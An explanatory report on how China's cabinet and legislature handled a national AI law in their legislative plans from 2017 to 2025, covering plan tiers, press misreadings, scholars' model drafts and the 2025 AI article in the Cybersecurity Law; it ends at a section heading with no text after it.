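# How China's legislative plans have treated a national AI law, 2017–2025

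## China's legislative plans and the 2017 call for AI laws

China has no single national law on artificial intelligence. It regulates AI through ministry rules and provisions in broader statutes. The idea of legislating for AI goes back at least to 2017, when the cabinet set target dates for AI laws and regulations. Since then, much of the public evidence of official intentions has come from legislative plans, in which the cabinet and the legislature list the laws they intend to work on. The cabinet's plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI Law, a standalone statute on the technology. In 2025, broader wording replaced it. The significance of the listing and its removal depends on what inclusion in a plan commits anyone to, which varies by plan and by tier.

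### Who writes national law

National statutes (法律) come from the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature. The full NPC meets once a year, and its Standing Committee (NPCSC) passes most laws between those sessions, by default after three rounds of review. The State Council, China's cabinet, can also issue regulations (行政法规), which can govern important matters. In 2018, State Council regulations governed 12 of China's 18 taxes and statutes governed only six, according to the *NPC Calendar* (2018) from NPC Observer, a website that tracks the legislature.

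The State Council, China's cabinet, also drafts many of the bills that the legislature passes. NPC Observer's *Analysis of 13th NPCSC Legislative Plan Pt. 2* (2020) attributes 70 of the 116 projects in the 2018 five-year plan to the State Council and about 35 to the legislature's own bodies. Ministries have the specialists and staff to draft bills, but their own interests can shape the text. When the Ministry of Finance drafted changes to the Budget Law, it deleted the clause giving the central bank authority to manage the national treasury, and a later version restored the clause only after experts and legislators objected.

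The Communist Party oversees both institutions. The NPC Standing Committee's 2019 annual legislative plan, *全国人大常委会2019年度立法工作计划*, required the committee's Party group to seek instructions from the Party centre on every major legislative matter. Legislative plans and important individual projects also had to go to a Party commission on law-based governance.

### Three plans and their tiers

The State Council's annual plan lists the draft laws it intends to send to the NPCSC and the regulations it intends to issue itself. USITO's *State Council Releases Legislative Work Plan for 2018* (2018) counts 58 projects in that year's plan: 16 draft laws for the NPCSC, 27 new regulations and measures, and 15 revisions of existing regulations. The plan names the ministry or agency that has to write each draft law. Both the Party centre and the State Council approved the 2018 plan, according to the notice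 that carried it, the State Council General Office's *国务院办公厅关于印发国务院2018年立法工作计划的通知* (2018).

The stronger tier for draft laws in this plan is the submission item (拟提请审议), a bill that the cabinet plans to send to the NPCSC that year. The weaker tier is the preparatory item (预备提请审议), a bill that ministries are still researching or drafting, with no commitment to submit it that year. Even a submission item reflects only the cabinet's own plans, and the NPCSC still has to schedule the bill, review it and vote on it.

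The NPCSC's annual plan lists bills that the committee will or may receive for review. The Council of Chairpersons, the committee's leadership body, approves a first version late in the preceding year and the final one in the spring. It approved the 2019 versions on 14 December 2018 and 12 April 2019. The firmest commitments in that plan were to ten bills already under review, nine of which had a month set for their next review and one of which had already become law. Next came 26 bills due for first review "at an appropriate time" (适时), with no month given. Last were the preparatory items (预备审议项目), 16 of which were named. The committee told the responsible bodies to proceed with research and drafting on these items, and left their review to depend on circumstances.

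Two of the 26 bills in the middle tier, a real estate tax law and a law on military-civil fusion, had dropped out of the legislature's plans by 2023, NPC Observer found when it compared successive five-year plans. The tax bill was dropped because the NPCSC had authorised the State Council in October 2021 to run pilots first, and two years later the pilots had yet to start. NPC Observer speculated that the military-civil fusion bill was dropped because foreign governments had grown suspicious of the policy and a dedicated statute might have drawn more attention than Beijing wanted. It also said the project might survive, less visibly, under a general heading on defence. A bill's removal from a plan therefore does not necessarily mean that the policy behind it has ended.

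Items can also move up. NPC Observer's *China's National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023) shows how priorities shift with the example of a revision of the Counterespionage Law, which rose from the preparatory tier and passed in April 2023. Perhaps more often, a preparatory item stays where it is. The Telecommunications Law was on the preparatory tier in both 2019 and 2023.

At the start of each term since 1993, the NPCSC has adopted a five-year legislative plan for that term, with the approval of the Party's central leadership. The plan sorts projects by how ready they are. In the translation by NPC Observer (2023), Category I holds draft laws whose conditions are "relatively ripe" and which should reach the NPCSC during the term. Category II holds drafts that need work without delay and will go forward once conditions ripen. Category III is a paragraph of unnumbered, mostly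 untitled topics that need more research before anyone decides whether a law is feasible.

Higher-ranked projects have been more likely to be reviewed. NPC Observer calculated that the two legislatures that sat between 2013 and 2023 reviewed, on average, about 75% of Category I projects and 25% of Category II projects, plus a handful from Category III and from outside the plan. Projects that were reviewed did not necessarily pass.

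None of this binds the legislature. Zhao Leji, the NPCSC's chairman, called the 2023 plan "aspirational and guiding in nature" and said the committee could adjust it to actual needs. Unlisted bills have several ways in:

- The NPCSC can put a Category III topic, or something absent from the five-year plan, into an annual plan or straight onto a session's agenda.
- Since 2018 the five-year plans have ended Category I with a paragraph that reserves room for unlisted bills needed to carry out Party decisions in certain areas. The legislature of 2018–2023 passed a fair number of military and national security laws this way.
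- It can adopt an extra plan, as it did for public health in April 2020, or rewrite the existing one, as it did in 2015 after two Party plenums had set new reform priorities.

In practice, though, the committee had been departing from its plans less often. Each of the three NPCSCs that sat between 1998 and 2013 considered at least twenty major bills from outside its five-year plan. The next one considered six, and its successor had considered three by September 2020, by NPC Observer's count. A topic's absence from the numbered lists is therefore a stronger sign than it was twenty years ago that the committee won't consider a bill on it, though it still might.

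### The 2017 AI plan

The State Council's *国务院关于印发新一代人工智能发展规划的通知* (2017), dated 8 July and published on 20 July, put AI law on the government's agenda, though it was not a legislative plan. It issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, a strategy to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation and to build a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, both by 2030. Most of the plan concerns research, industry and talent. Law appears near the end, as the first of six supporting measures.

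Still, the State Council set target dates. By 2020 China was to have a first set of ethical norms, policies and regulations (政策法规) in some areas. By 2025 it was to have "initially" established a system of AI laws and regulations (法律法规), ethical norms and policies, along with the ability to assess and control AI security risks. By 2030 that system was to be "more complete". The word for statutes, 法律, first appears in the 2025 target, so the 2020 target could be met without action by the legislature.

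The measure on law calls for research on civil and criminal liability where AI is used, the protection of privacy and property, and the secure use of information. It also calls for a system of traceability and accountability, and for clarifying the 法律主体 of AI and the rights, obligations and responsibilities that go with it. *Full Translation* (2017), by the China specialists at DigiChina, renders the term as "main body", but it means a legal subject, someone or something that can hold rights and owe duties. The drafters did not specify whether they meant the people and companies behind an AI system or the system itself.

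A separate measure deals with supervision. Regulators were to hold designers accountable and monitor applications, so that oversight would run from algorithm design through product development to use. The State Council also wanted codes of conduct for developers and heavier penalties for data abuse, privacy violations and breaches of ethics.

The Chinese text clearly suggests that the State Council was asking for a body of law rather than a single AI statute. Chinese nouns have no plural, so 法律 alone could mean one law or many, but the targets pair it with regulations and place both within a "system" (体系). The text never names a standalone AI Law (人工智能法) or assigns a ministry to draft one. It calls for research on liability and privacy. The only rules that the State Council wanted ministries to speed up were safety regulations (法规, not 法律) for particular fields with a good base of applications,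 and it named autonomous driving and service robots.

The arrangements for carrying out the plan fit this reading, because neither of the bodies responsible is legislative. A leading group on reform of the science and technology system was to promote AI-related laws and regulations, and an office in the Ministry of Science and Technology was to push the plan as a whole.

The plan leaves room for a single statute within such a system, but it is weak evidence of a promise to write one. The 2025 target is also loose enough that officials could meet it in different ways. In October 2025, weeks before the deadline, the NPCSC was preparing to add one article of principle on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, according to CCTV News' *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025).

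### Data laws first, 2018 to 2022

The legislature first included AI in a plan of its own in September 2018, when the 13th NPCSC's five-year plan gave AI legislation a low placement, in Category III. USITO's *NPC Releases Five-Year Legislation Plan* describes the project as under research and assessment, with review to follow "once mature". Two related bills, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Data Security Law, went into Category I. USITO's list assigns both to the Standing Committee rather than the State Council, so the usual route through a ministry did not apply. The committee's legal drafting staff, the Legislative Affairs Commission, tends to get bills that fall under no single specialist committee, and NPC Observer cites the personal information law as an example.

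At a press conference on 4 March 2019, Zhang Yesui, spokesperson for the annual NPC session, said that the five-year plan already contained several projects closely related to AI, and named the two data laws and a revision of the Science and Technology Progress Law. He placed legislation on AI as such among the matters for prompt study (抓紧研究), which is roughly what Category III means. English-language reports made his remarks sound more like a commitment. Xinhua's *China to legislate on personal information protection, AI* (2019) reported that the NPCSC would work on "a number of laws relevant to artificial intelligence", and China Daily's *Highlights of news conference of NPC session* (2019) went further and called AI legislation "a priority".

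Zhang argued that day for a dedicated law on personal data, but not for one on AI. Rules on personal data were spread across the criminal law, the civil law, consumer law, the Cybersecurity Law and the E-Commerce Law, and Zhang said China needed one targeted law to bring them together.

The annual plan shows which English version came closer. The Council of Chairpersons revised it less than six weeks later, and the revised plan listed both data laws among the 26 bills for first review. AI did not appear in the plan, even among the preparatory items. The NPCSC passed the Data Security Law in June 2021 and the Personal Information Protection Law that August, and it revised the Science and Technology Progress Law in December. Together, the two data laws covered much of what the State Council had wanted in 2017 on privacy and the secure use of information. Neither set general rules on liability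 for harm caused by AI systems or settled the question of AI's legal subject.

The NPC Standing Committee's 2021 legislative work plan (*全国人大常委会2021年度立法工作计划*) called for more legislation in "emerging fields" (新兴领域), a term broad enough to include AI. AI legislation had still not become a numbered project when the 13th NPC's term ended in March 2023. That September, the new five-year plan moved it up from Category III, but only to the paragraph on unlisted bills at the end of Category I.

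## The draft AI Law in the 2023 and 2024 plans

The State Council's annual plan of June 2023 listed a draft AI Law (人工智能法草案) among its preparatory items, the weaker of the plan's two tiers. An annex to the plan, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位*, first lists 17 numbered submission items, each followed by its drafting body in brackets. The central bank is listed for the revised Anti-Money Laundering Law, for example, and the Ministry of Education for the Preschool Education Law. The 34 preparatory items follow in one long unnumbered sentence, with no drafting bodies given. The AI Law is the 25th, between a Radio and Television Law and a Pharmacists Law.

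The AI Law's position as 25th probably means little, since the sentence seems to group bills loosely by subject. The lack of a named drafter matters more. The annex doesn't show which ministry was in charge of the AI Law, or whether any was. On related subjects, the State Council used the same annex to assign the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, to draft regulations on network data security and the protection of minors online. However, no preparatory item has a named drafter, so the omission reflects the AI Law's tier and not a particular lack of enthusiasm for AI.

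### How the press read the listing

Some news reports that week made the listing sound much firmer. Feng (2023) reported in the South China Morning Post article *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023* that China was expected to have a draft ready for lawmakers "within this year". The state-run Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) went further, reporting that a draft "will be submitted" to the NPCSC in 2023. *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023), published the same day by the business news outlet Caixin, was more careful. It described the State Council as preparing a draft and called the timeline unclear, which is about all a preparatory listing can support.

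The mistake apparently came about because Feng added the two tiers together. She counted the AI Law among "more than 50 measures up for review", and the 17 submission items and 34 preparatory items total 51.

The mistake is easy to make because the preparatory items have no heading of their own in the annex. They are listed under the heading for bills that the State Council plans to submit (拟提请), in a sentence that begins with "preparing to submit" (预备提请). To an ordinary reader of Chinese, the two phrases may well sound equally close to action. Only the conventions of legislative planning make "preparing to submit" a lower tier. However, the heading gives the number of bills as 17, and the State Council (2023) used the same number in its English summary of the plan. The summary named food security, infectious diseases and cultural relics as subjects of the 17 draft laws, and did not mention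 AI.

The NPCSC's own annual plan, released eight days before the State Council's, scheduled 35 bills for review in 2023 and put 25 more on its preparatory tier. NPC Observer listed ten new laws on that lower tier, including the Telecommunications Law and a law on cybercrime, but not an AI law. The committee left room for unlisted bills on a few subjects, including cybersecurity governance, and an AI bill could perhaps have been added that way. AI is also absent from the committee's general work priorities for the year (*全国人大常委会2023年度工作要点*), which it finalised on the same day as the legislative plan. The closest reference is a call for legislation in "emerging fields", a broad term the committee had also used in 2021.

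Timing may account for some of this. The committee's leaders approved the first version of both documents in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and the final versions on 14 April 2023. By June, the Cyberspace Administration had published draft rules for generative AI. Both Feng and Caixin linked the State Council's listing to the rapid rise of ChatGPT. Still, the bill was never likely to reach lawmakers by December, because it was missing from the legislature's plan for the year and the State Council's plan named no drafter for it.

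### The five-year plan of September 2023

On 7 September 2023, three months after the State Council listed the AI Law, the NPCSC released its legislative plan for the term ending in 2028. The plan has 130 numbered projects, 79 in Category I and 51 in Category II, and none of them is an AI law.

The AI Law's omission from the five-year plan is unlikely to have been an oversight. The State Council's June plan had 34 preparatory items, and the other 33 are all in the five-year plan that NPC Observer translated, with 24 in Category I and nine in Category II. Two of them seem to have new titles, and two appear in brackets as bills to be considered together with a related one. The drafters had evidently thought about AI, because they included it in the paragraph on unlisted bills at the end of Category I.

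The NPCSC had turned other vague topics into named bills. NPC Observer (2023) identified five topics that the NPCSC had promoted from the unnumbered Category III of the previous plan. Four became titled projects, such as the Territorial Spatial Planning Law and the Social Credit Development Law. The fifth, AI, was listed as "healthy development of artificial intelligence" (人工智能健康发展), without a bill title.

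The paragraph gives the NPCSC a wide choice of instruments. Where the Party centre's decisions require it, the committee may make, amend, repeal or interpret laws, or adopt a decision that is not a statute, to advance several listed aims. These include "scientific and technological innovation and the healthy development of artificial intelligence". The committee is to schedule such measures "at the appropriate time". A standalone AI Law would qualify, and so would a few clauses on AI in another statute. One possible statute was the Cybersecurity Law. Its revision was the last numbered project in Category I, and two years later the NPCSC was preparing to add an article on AI to it.

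NPC Observer reads the closing paragraph as giving AI legislation the same priority as any other Category I project, but not as meaning that the NPCSC will definitely consider an AI law. This may slightly overstate the priority. A numbered Category I project has a title and a named body that must submit it or lead the drafting, while an AI bill under the closing paragraph has neither and would first need someone to decide that Party policy called for it.

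The 2025 plans replaced the named law with the "healthy development" wording, but the Party leadership had already approved that wording for the legislature's most important planning document by September 2023. The State Council listed a draft AI Law again in May 2024, so the two wordings coexisted for well over a year. They were also compatible, because the State Council could prepare a bill called the AI Law and the document's closing paragraph would allow the legislature to consider it. The "healthy development" wording alone therefore doesn't show that officials changed their minds in 2025.

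### Preliminary research and unofficial drafts

A reply from one of the NPC's committees gives a better idea of how far the work had got by the end of 2023. NPC delegates can introduce bills at the annual session, and these almost always ask the legislature to pass a particular law. The NPC has not acted directly on such a bill in decades, according to *January 2024*, an issue of NPC Observer's newsletter (Changhao, 2024). It refers the bills to its special committees, which consult the agencies concerned and report back towards the end of the year. One of the 271 bills introduced in 2023, from Fang Lan and others, proposed an AI Law to protect human rights, regulate AI ethics, set up a regulatory framework and promote international cooperation.

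The Education, Science, Culture and Public Health Committee replied that the relevant State Council agencies had been doing preliminary research on AI legislation, particularly on privacy and tort liability (who pays when an AI system causes harm). It promised to study the major issues itself and to urge the agencies to take up the delegates' proposals and speed up drafting. An AI Law might then enter an NPCSC annual plan "when the conditions are ripe".

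The committee's reply to Fang's group was friendly but set no date. Delegates who proposed a law against animal abuse, by contrast, were told that special legislation faced important challenges, and the committee handling their bill agreed. Delegates who wanted a Plant Protection Law got much the same answer as Fang's group, including the reference to ripe conditions. The committee evidently thought an AI statute was a reasonable goal. But "preliminary research" comes well before a draft ready for lawmakers, which readers of the June press reports would have expected by then. Privacy and liability were also among the subjects the State Council had set for research in 2017.

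The government published no official draft in 2023 or 2024. Feng noted in June 2023 that no details of the law were public. The following spring, the law firm Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) described the draft as unavailable to the public. It is unknown whether a complete text existed inside the government.

Several texts that looked like draft laws circulated, but scholars wrote all of them. The earliest came in August 2023 from a research group at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is an English version, and DigiChina's editors label the original an "unofficial scholars' draft". The text has numbered articles and an opening clause that invokes the constitution, so a reader who didn't see the label could mistake it for a government bill.

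The scholars proposed a licensing system built around a "negative list". A new National AI Office would lead the drafting of the list, choosing AI products and services by their importance to the economy and society and the harm that could follow from attack or misuse. Anyone wanting to develop or provide something on the list would first need a permit. The applicant would have to be a legal person established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge, and would need systems for quality control, data security and ethics review, among other things. The office would have to decide within 45 days of accepting a complete application, though it could extend this by ten days. Developers and providers of anything not on the list would only have to file with the authorities. The law would also cover activities abroad that affected China's national security, its public interests, or the rights of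 its people and organisations.

On 16 March 2024, seven law schools produced a separate proposal, which Akin Gump's *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024) describes as intended for the legislature to consider. On 16 April, a group of law institutes and universities issued version 2.0 of the model law, which distinguished more clearly between permits for AI on the negative list and registration for the rest, to spare companies excessive compliance costs. These proposals show that Chinese legal scholars took a standalone law seriously enough to draft one in full more than once, but they are poor evidence of what the ministries were drafting. The State Council had not adopted any of them, and the negative list can be attributed only to the scholars unless an official text containing the same idea is found.

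### Two wordings in May 2024

The NPCSC and the State Council released their 2024 plans on consecutive days, and the plans described AI legislation differently. The NPCSC's plan (*全国人大常委会2024年度立法工作计划*) came out on 8 May. The committee's leaders had approved a first version in December 2023 and revised it on 16 April. The plan lists 16 bills for further review and 23 for first review, none of them on AI. AI appears at the end of the preparatory tier, after the titled bills, where the committee calls for research into "legislative projects" (立法项目) on several subjects, including internet governance and "the healthy development of artificial intelligence".

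The NPCSC used the "healthy development" wording in its 2024 annual plan, a year before the State Council dropped the named law. The same sentence begins with research into a comprehensive law (综合性法律) on finance, so the drafters were willing to call an untitled project a single law when they had one in mind. For AI they mentioned only legislative projects, alongside the fiscal and tax system and internet governance, both of which were Category III topics in the five-year plan.

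NPC Observer (2024) counted 23 titled bills on this preparatory tier and judged that such bills would most likely pass eventually, though probably not come up for review that year. The forecast of eventual passage applied to the titled bills, and NPC Observer treated the research topics separately. The committee of delegates that answered Fang's proposal had spoken of putting an AI Law into an annual plan, but the next plan listed AI as a research topic rather than a titled bill.

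The State Council released its own plan a day later (State Council, *China to step up legislation for 2024*, 2024). It contained 21 submission items, four more than in 2023 (China IP Law Update, *China's State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan*, 2024). According to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the draft AI Law was a preparatory item, as in 2023, rather than a submission item. The State Council had therefore kept the title that the NPCSC avoided.

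Some other bills had advanced in the meantime. Of the 34 preparatory items in the State Council's 2023 plan, seven were on the NPCSC's list for first review in 2024, and two of those, amendments to the Accounting Law and the Statistics Law, had their first review that April. The revision of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law rose from preparatory item to submission item in the State Council's own plan, with the market regulator as its drafter. Most of the 34, like the AI Law, did not advance this far. Submission items, the higher tier, did not always advance either. The Social Assistance Law was a submission item in 2023, with two ministries assigned to it, but was on the NPCSC's preparatory tier in 2024.

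Akin Gump nevertheless repeated the earlier misreading, telling clients that under the 2024 plan the State Council would submit the draft AI Law to the NPCSC that year. The firm's note is dated 16 April, more than three weeks before the State Council released the plan. The firm may have used the date of the scholars' model law, which the note also covers, or confused the 2024 plan with the 2023 one.

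At a Beijing conference on internet law on 11 July 2024, Wang Hongyu, head of the research office of the NPCSC's Legislative Affairs Commission, described an approach to AI legislation in which a general AI law was only one part. Geopolitechs' account of the speech called it the fullest official explanation so far and noted that Wang would have needed the commission's approval to give it.

Wang argued that failing to develop was itself the greatest insecurity (不发展就是最大的不安全) and that too much pursuit of safety could cost China its competitive position. He cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which is often blamed for holding back the country's car industry. His proposals relied heavily on law that already existed:

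- Courts and lawmakers would first stretch current rules by interpretation, for instance on whether developers may train large models on copyrighted work.
- Local governments or the State Council would receive authority to legislate for particular uses, as China had done with connected vehicles.
- Where industry urgently needed rules, the legislature would pass short, narrow laws or amend existing ones.

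In this scheme, Wang still wanted general AI legislation to address common and basic questions and fit with the data and cybersecurity laws, but to leave much of the detail on risk and liability to rules for specific uses.

Geopolitechs called Wang's commission the body responsible for drafting the AI law. That seems inconsistent with the committee's reply to Fang's group, which said State Council agencies were doing the research, and with the bill's listing in the State Council's own plan. More than a year after the bill first appeared in that plan, outsiders still could not be sure who was writing it. Geopolitechs concluded from the speech that China would not enact an AI law for at least another two to three years, and expected guidelines and safety standards to matter more to companies in the meantime.

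## How the 2025 plans replaced the named law with broader wording

In its 2025 plan, the State Council stopped listing a draft AI Law. It still promised legislation on AI, but without naming a specific law. The NPCSC kept the similarly broad wording of its 2024 plan. That October, it added one article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law.

### The March work report

Zhao Leji, the NPCSC's chairman, presented the committee's annual work report to the full NPC on 8 March. In the official English text, which *March 2025* (Changhao, 2025) reproduces with light edits, the committee promises to "intensify research on legislation in emerging sectors such as artificial intelligence". The other sectors are the digital economy, big data, autonomous driving, aerospace and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and other low-flying aircraft. The committee's work priorities for the year, *全国人大常委会2025年度工作要点*,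 finalised on 18 April, list the same six fields in the same order and use the phrase 加强立法研究, "strengthen legislative research".

The promise was separate from the 34 titled bills that the committee tentatively scheduled for the year. Cao (2025), in *Lawmakers to focus on AI, other emerging fields*, reported it accurately for China Daily, which in 2019 had turned a similar remark into "a priority". *China's top legislature charts deliberate path on AI, new tech legislation* (2025), from the regulatory news service MLex, took the wording as a sign of caution about comprehensive AI legislation. That seems right, but the NPCSC had already shown similar caution in 2018 and 2024, when it treated AI as a research topic without naming an AI law.

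### The State Council's plan

The State Council released its annual plan, *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), on 14 May. It has 16 submission items and 25 preparatory items, and the AI Law is not among them. The Radio and Television Law, which came just before the AI Law in the 2023 list, is still a preparatory item.

AI appears instead in the plan's main text, in a separate sentence: 推进人工智能健康发展立法工作, "advance legislative work for the healthy development of artificial intelligence". The sentence ends a paragraph on science, education and culture, just after a list of regulations that ministries were preparing to revise, such as those on copyright and historic towns. It names no bill, drafter or date. The annex that lists the year's projects, the State Council's *《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2025), does not mention AI.

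The State Council treated one other subject, outbound investment, the same way. In the paragraph on foreign-related law, it wrote 推进对外投资立法, "advance legislation on outbound investment", but listed no matching project in the annex. It may use this kind of sentence when it wants legislation on a subject but isn't ready to commit to a particular bill.

An AI Law could also have remained under study without being listed. The State Council told ministries to continue research on projects that were "under study but not included" in the plan, and it left an open category for any project that the Party centre or the State Council itself might assign. The published plan is also marked as abridged (本文有删减), so an item's absence is not quite proof that officials had removed it from the full plan. But it seems unlikely that they cut an AI Law only from the public version, since they had published the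 title in both previous years.

Brief summaries made the change easy to miss. MLex's *China's State Council unveils its 2025 legislative agenda* (2025) reported the new sentence on AI but did not mention the removal of the named law. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025), a note from a research firm that follows Chinese policy, said the law "did not advance on the priority ladder". That is a reasonable guide to timing but understates the change, because the law was no longer listed even as a preparatory item.

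### The NPCSC's plan

The NPCSC seems to have released its own legislative plan on the same day. NPC Observer's *Chinese Legislature's 2025 Oversight Agenda* (2025) dates the release of the committee's oversight plan to 14 May, and the Supreme People's Procuratorate's *Procuratorial public interest litigation law to be reviewed* (2025) describes the oversight and legislative plans as released together. The committee's leaders had approved a first version in December 2024 and revised it on 18 April.

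The legislative plan, *全国人大常委会2025年度立法工作计划*, lists 14 bills already under review and 23 for first review. It includes all 34 bills from the March report. The other three are the tendering law and the central bank law, which the committee had added since March, and a law on NPC delegates that had already passed. The committee did not add an AI bill.

The preparatory tier has 22 titled bills, followed by "legislative projects" (立法项目) on the fiscal and tax system, unlawful conduct online, and the "healthy development of artificial intelligence" (人工智能健康发展). The closing instruction is that the parties concerned are to press on with research and drafting, and the committee will arrange review as circumstances allow (由有关方面抓紧开展调研和起草工作，视情安排审议).

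The State Council dropped the AI Law from its list of draft laws, but the NPCSC kept AI legislation on its agenda. The NPCSC had not listed an AI Law by name, and it kept the topic on the same tier as the year before, using wording from the 2023 five-year plan.

The timeline in Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) makes the change look bigger than it was, because it repeats the old confusion between the two tiers by describing the AI Law in the 2023 and 2024 plans as a project "to be submitted for review".

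### Research, drafting and "advancing legislation"

"Research" (研究 or 调研) is the weakest of the three commitments, because officials can finish it and decide against a law. They did so, at least for now, with the low-altitude economy, another of the six fields in the March report. Delegates at the 2025 NPC session proposed a law to promote it. *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* (Changhao, 2026) reports that national regulators replied that the industry was still moving from experiment to regulated development and that other countries had little mature experience to offer. Where the need was urgent, they preferred a variety of instruments, including lower-level regulations. The NPC committee handling the bill agreed and recommended more research. Delegates also proposed an AI Law that year, but Changhao found no meaningful update on it in the committees' year-end reports.

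"Drafting" (起草) is a stronger commitment because somebody has to produce a text. Under the 2025 plan, the body drafting a bill that goes through the State Council must consult the other ministries whose responsibilities the bill affects. It then sends the text to the Ministry of Justice, which can return a draft that fails the procedural rules. The Ministry of Justice can also organise the drafting itself for major, urgent projects that the Party centre considers highly important.

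The NPCSC's plan called for both research and drafting on AI, but this probably wasn't a step up from the research promised in March. The same instruction covers the whole preparatory tier, from the Telecommunications Law to a law on Antarctica, and the committee gave much the same instruction for its preparatory items in 2019. The AI entry also doesn't specify what the "parties concerned" were to draft, since it gives no title and could cover several texts.

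The State Council's phrase, "advancing legislative work" (推进立法工作), is harder to rank. It implies that some legislation will follow, which "research" does not, but it doesn't specify a stage, so a ministry could comply by commissioning a study or by finishing a bill. A preparatory listing at least names the statute officials have in mind. By that measure, the State Council's commitment was weaker in 2025 than in 2024.

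The word "legislation" also leaves the choice of instrument open, as the five-year plan had, and in the State Council's plan it can include regulations. Both 2025 plans list several ways to legislate for reform:

- pass a new law where reform needs one;
- authorise a trial first, where conditions are not ripe for a law;
- amend several existing laws together, where a policy is already settled.

The vague wording of the 2024 and 2025 plans did not rule out a named AI bill in a later plan, because an untitled topic can move quickly. In the NPCSC's 2024 plan, the sentence that mentioned AI also listed research into a comprehensive law on finance. A year later, the NPCSC listed a Finance Law for first review, and the State Council's plan listed it for submission, with the central bank and three other financial regulators as drafters. AI was still an untitled topic on the preparatory tier. Similar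 progress on AI would have meant a title, a drafter and a place on a higher tier.

The State Council and the NPCSC did not always agree on how ready a bill was. Of the 16 draft laws that the State Council planned to submit in 2025, the NPCSC listed 11 for first review and put five on its preparatory tier, including revisions of the Trademark Law and the Water Law. Even if the State Council had moved the AI Law up to its list of bills to submit, the NPCSC might have left it for a later year.

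### The "AI Plus" opinions

The State Council returned to AI legislation in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a policy document on spreading AI through the economy, public services and government. It issued the document, usually called the "AI Plus" opinions, on 21 August and published it five days later. The passage on legislation is one sentence in the thirteenth of 14 numbered sections on policy. It calls for improving AI laws, regulations and ethical guidelines, and advancing legislative work related to the healthy development of AI (完善人工智能法律法规、伦理准则等，推进人工智能健康发展相关立法工作).

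The second half almost repeats the May plan but adds 相关 ("related"), which loosens the wording a little further. In the first half, the State Council paired laws with regulations and ethics, much as it had in 2017. The verb "improve" (完善) suggests building on existing rules, though that could include adding a new statute. The next sentence calls for better management of AI safety assessments and filings, under which companies register their services with regulators. This administrative work doesn't depend on an AI Law.

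In 2025, unlike in 2017, the State Council set target dates only for the use of AI. New smart devices and AI agents were to reach adoption rates above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, and China was to enter a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035. The State Council set no date for legislation and assigned no ministry to draft it. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, was to coordinate the initiative as a whole.

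The opinions repeat the Party and government's general direction on AI law, but they are weak evidence about a particular bill. Three months after the change in May, the State Council again used "healthy development" instead of the title of a law, which shows that the change was not a drafting error in one document.

### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

The legislation on AI that did pass in 2025, a revision of the Cybersecurity Law, was never on the State Council's list for the year. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* names its main drafters as the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body, and the NPCSC's own Legislative Affairs Commission. The cyberspace office held public consultations on its drafts in September 2022 and in March and April 2025, and the Council of Chairpersons then submitted the bill. The NPCSC reviewed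 it from 8 to 12 September and from 24 to 28 October, and passed it on the last day, after two rounds of review instead of the usual three. The revision took effect on 1 January 2026.

The September draft had no AI content. Caixin Global reports that the AI provision was added to the second draft after suggestions from lawmakers and the public. It was enacted less than seven weeks after the September draft. Wang Xiang, spokesperson for the Legislative Affairs Commission, announced it on 23 October as a "provision of principle" (原则性规定). According to CCTV News, he said the revision as a whole took a "small incision" (小切口) approach to legal liability, changing a few rules and leaving the rest of the law in place. *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (Cao, 2025) reports that he described the aim as meeting the new challenges that AI poses online while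 promoting its healthy and orderly development.

The provision became Article 20, and Jin Xin (2026) gives the Chinese text in *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行*. Under it, the state supports basic research on AI and work on key technologies such as algorithms, and promotes infrastructure such as training data and computing power. The state also improves ethical norms, strengthens risk monitoring and safety supervision, and "promotes the application and healthy development of AI" (促进人工智能应用和健康发展). A further provision supports the use of AI to improve cybersecurity. The phrase from the legislative plans was now in a statute, but as a state policy goal.

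Article 20 creates no direct duty for AI companies. The subject of its main sentence is "the state", and the article contains no licence requirement, no definition of AI and no rule on who pays for harm. It gives the state only general duties, without specifying which body must improve ethical norms or strengthen supervision, or by when.

English summaries tend to emphasize only part of the article. The Library of Congress's *China* (2026) describes the support for research and infrastructure but omits ethics and supervision. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, introduces the AI additions as language about state support, including for the security of AI programs. By contrast, Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025) refers to "a framework" for safety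 and development, which overstates the scope of a single article.

Zhang Yanlai, director of Zhejiang Kenting Law Firm, told Caixin Global that the article gives future AI safety regulations a legal foundation. Companies would have nothing new to comply with until regulators wrote those regulations.

The parts of the amendment with immediate force apply to network operators whether or not they use AI. According to the Library of Congress, the maximum fine for critical infrastructure operators whose neglect of their security duties has especially grave consequences rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan. For other operators whose neglect has grave consequences, it rose from 100,000 to 2 million yuan. The amendment also extended the law's reach abroad from attacks on critical infrastructure to any activity that endangers China's cybersecurity. An AI company that runs a network in China faces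 the higher fines for breaching general security rules, not for breaching Article 20.

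## What explains the change, and what the 2026 plans show

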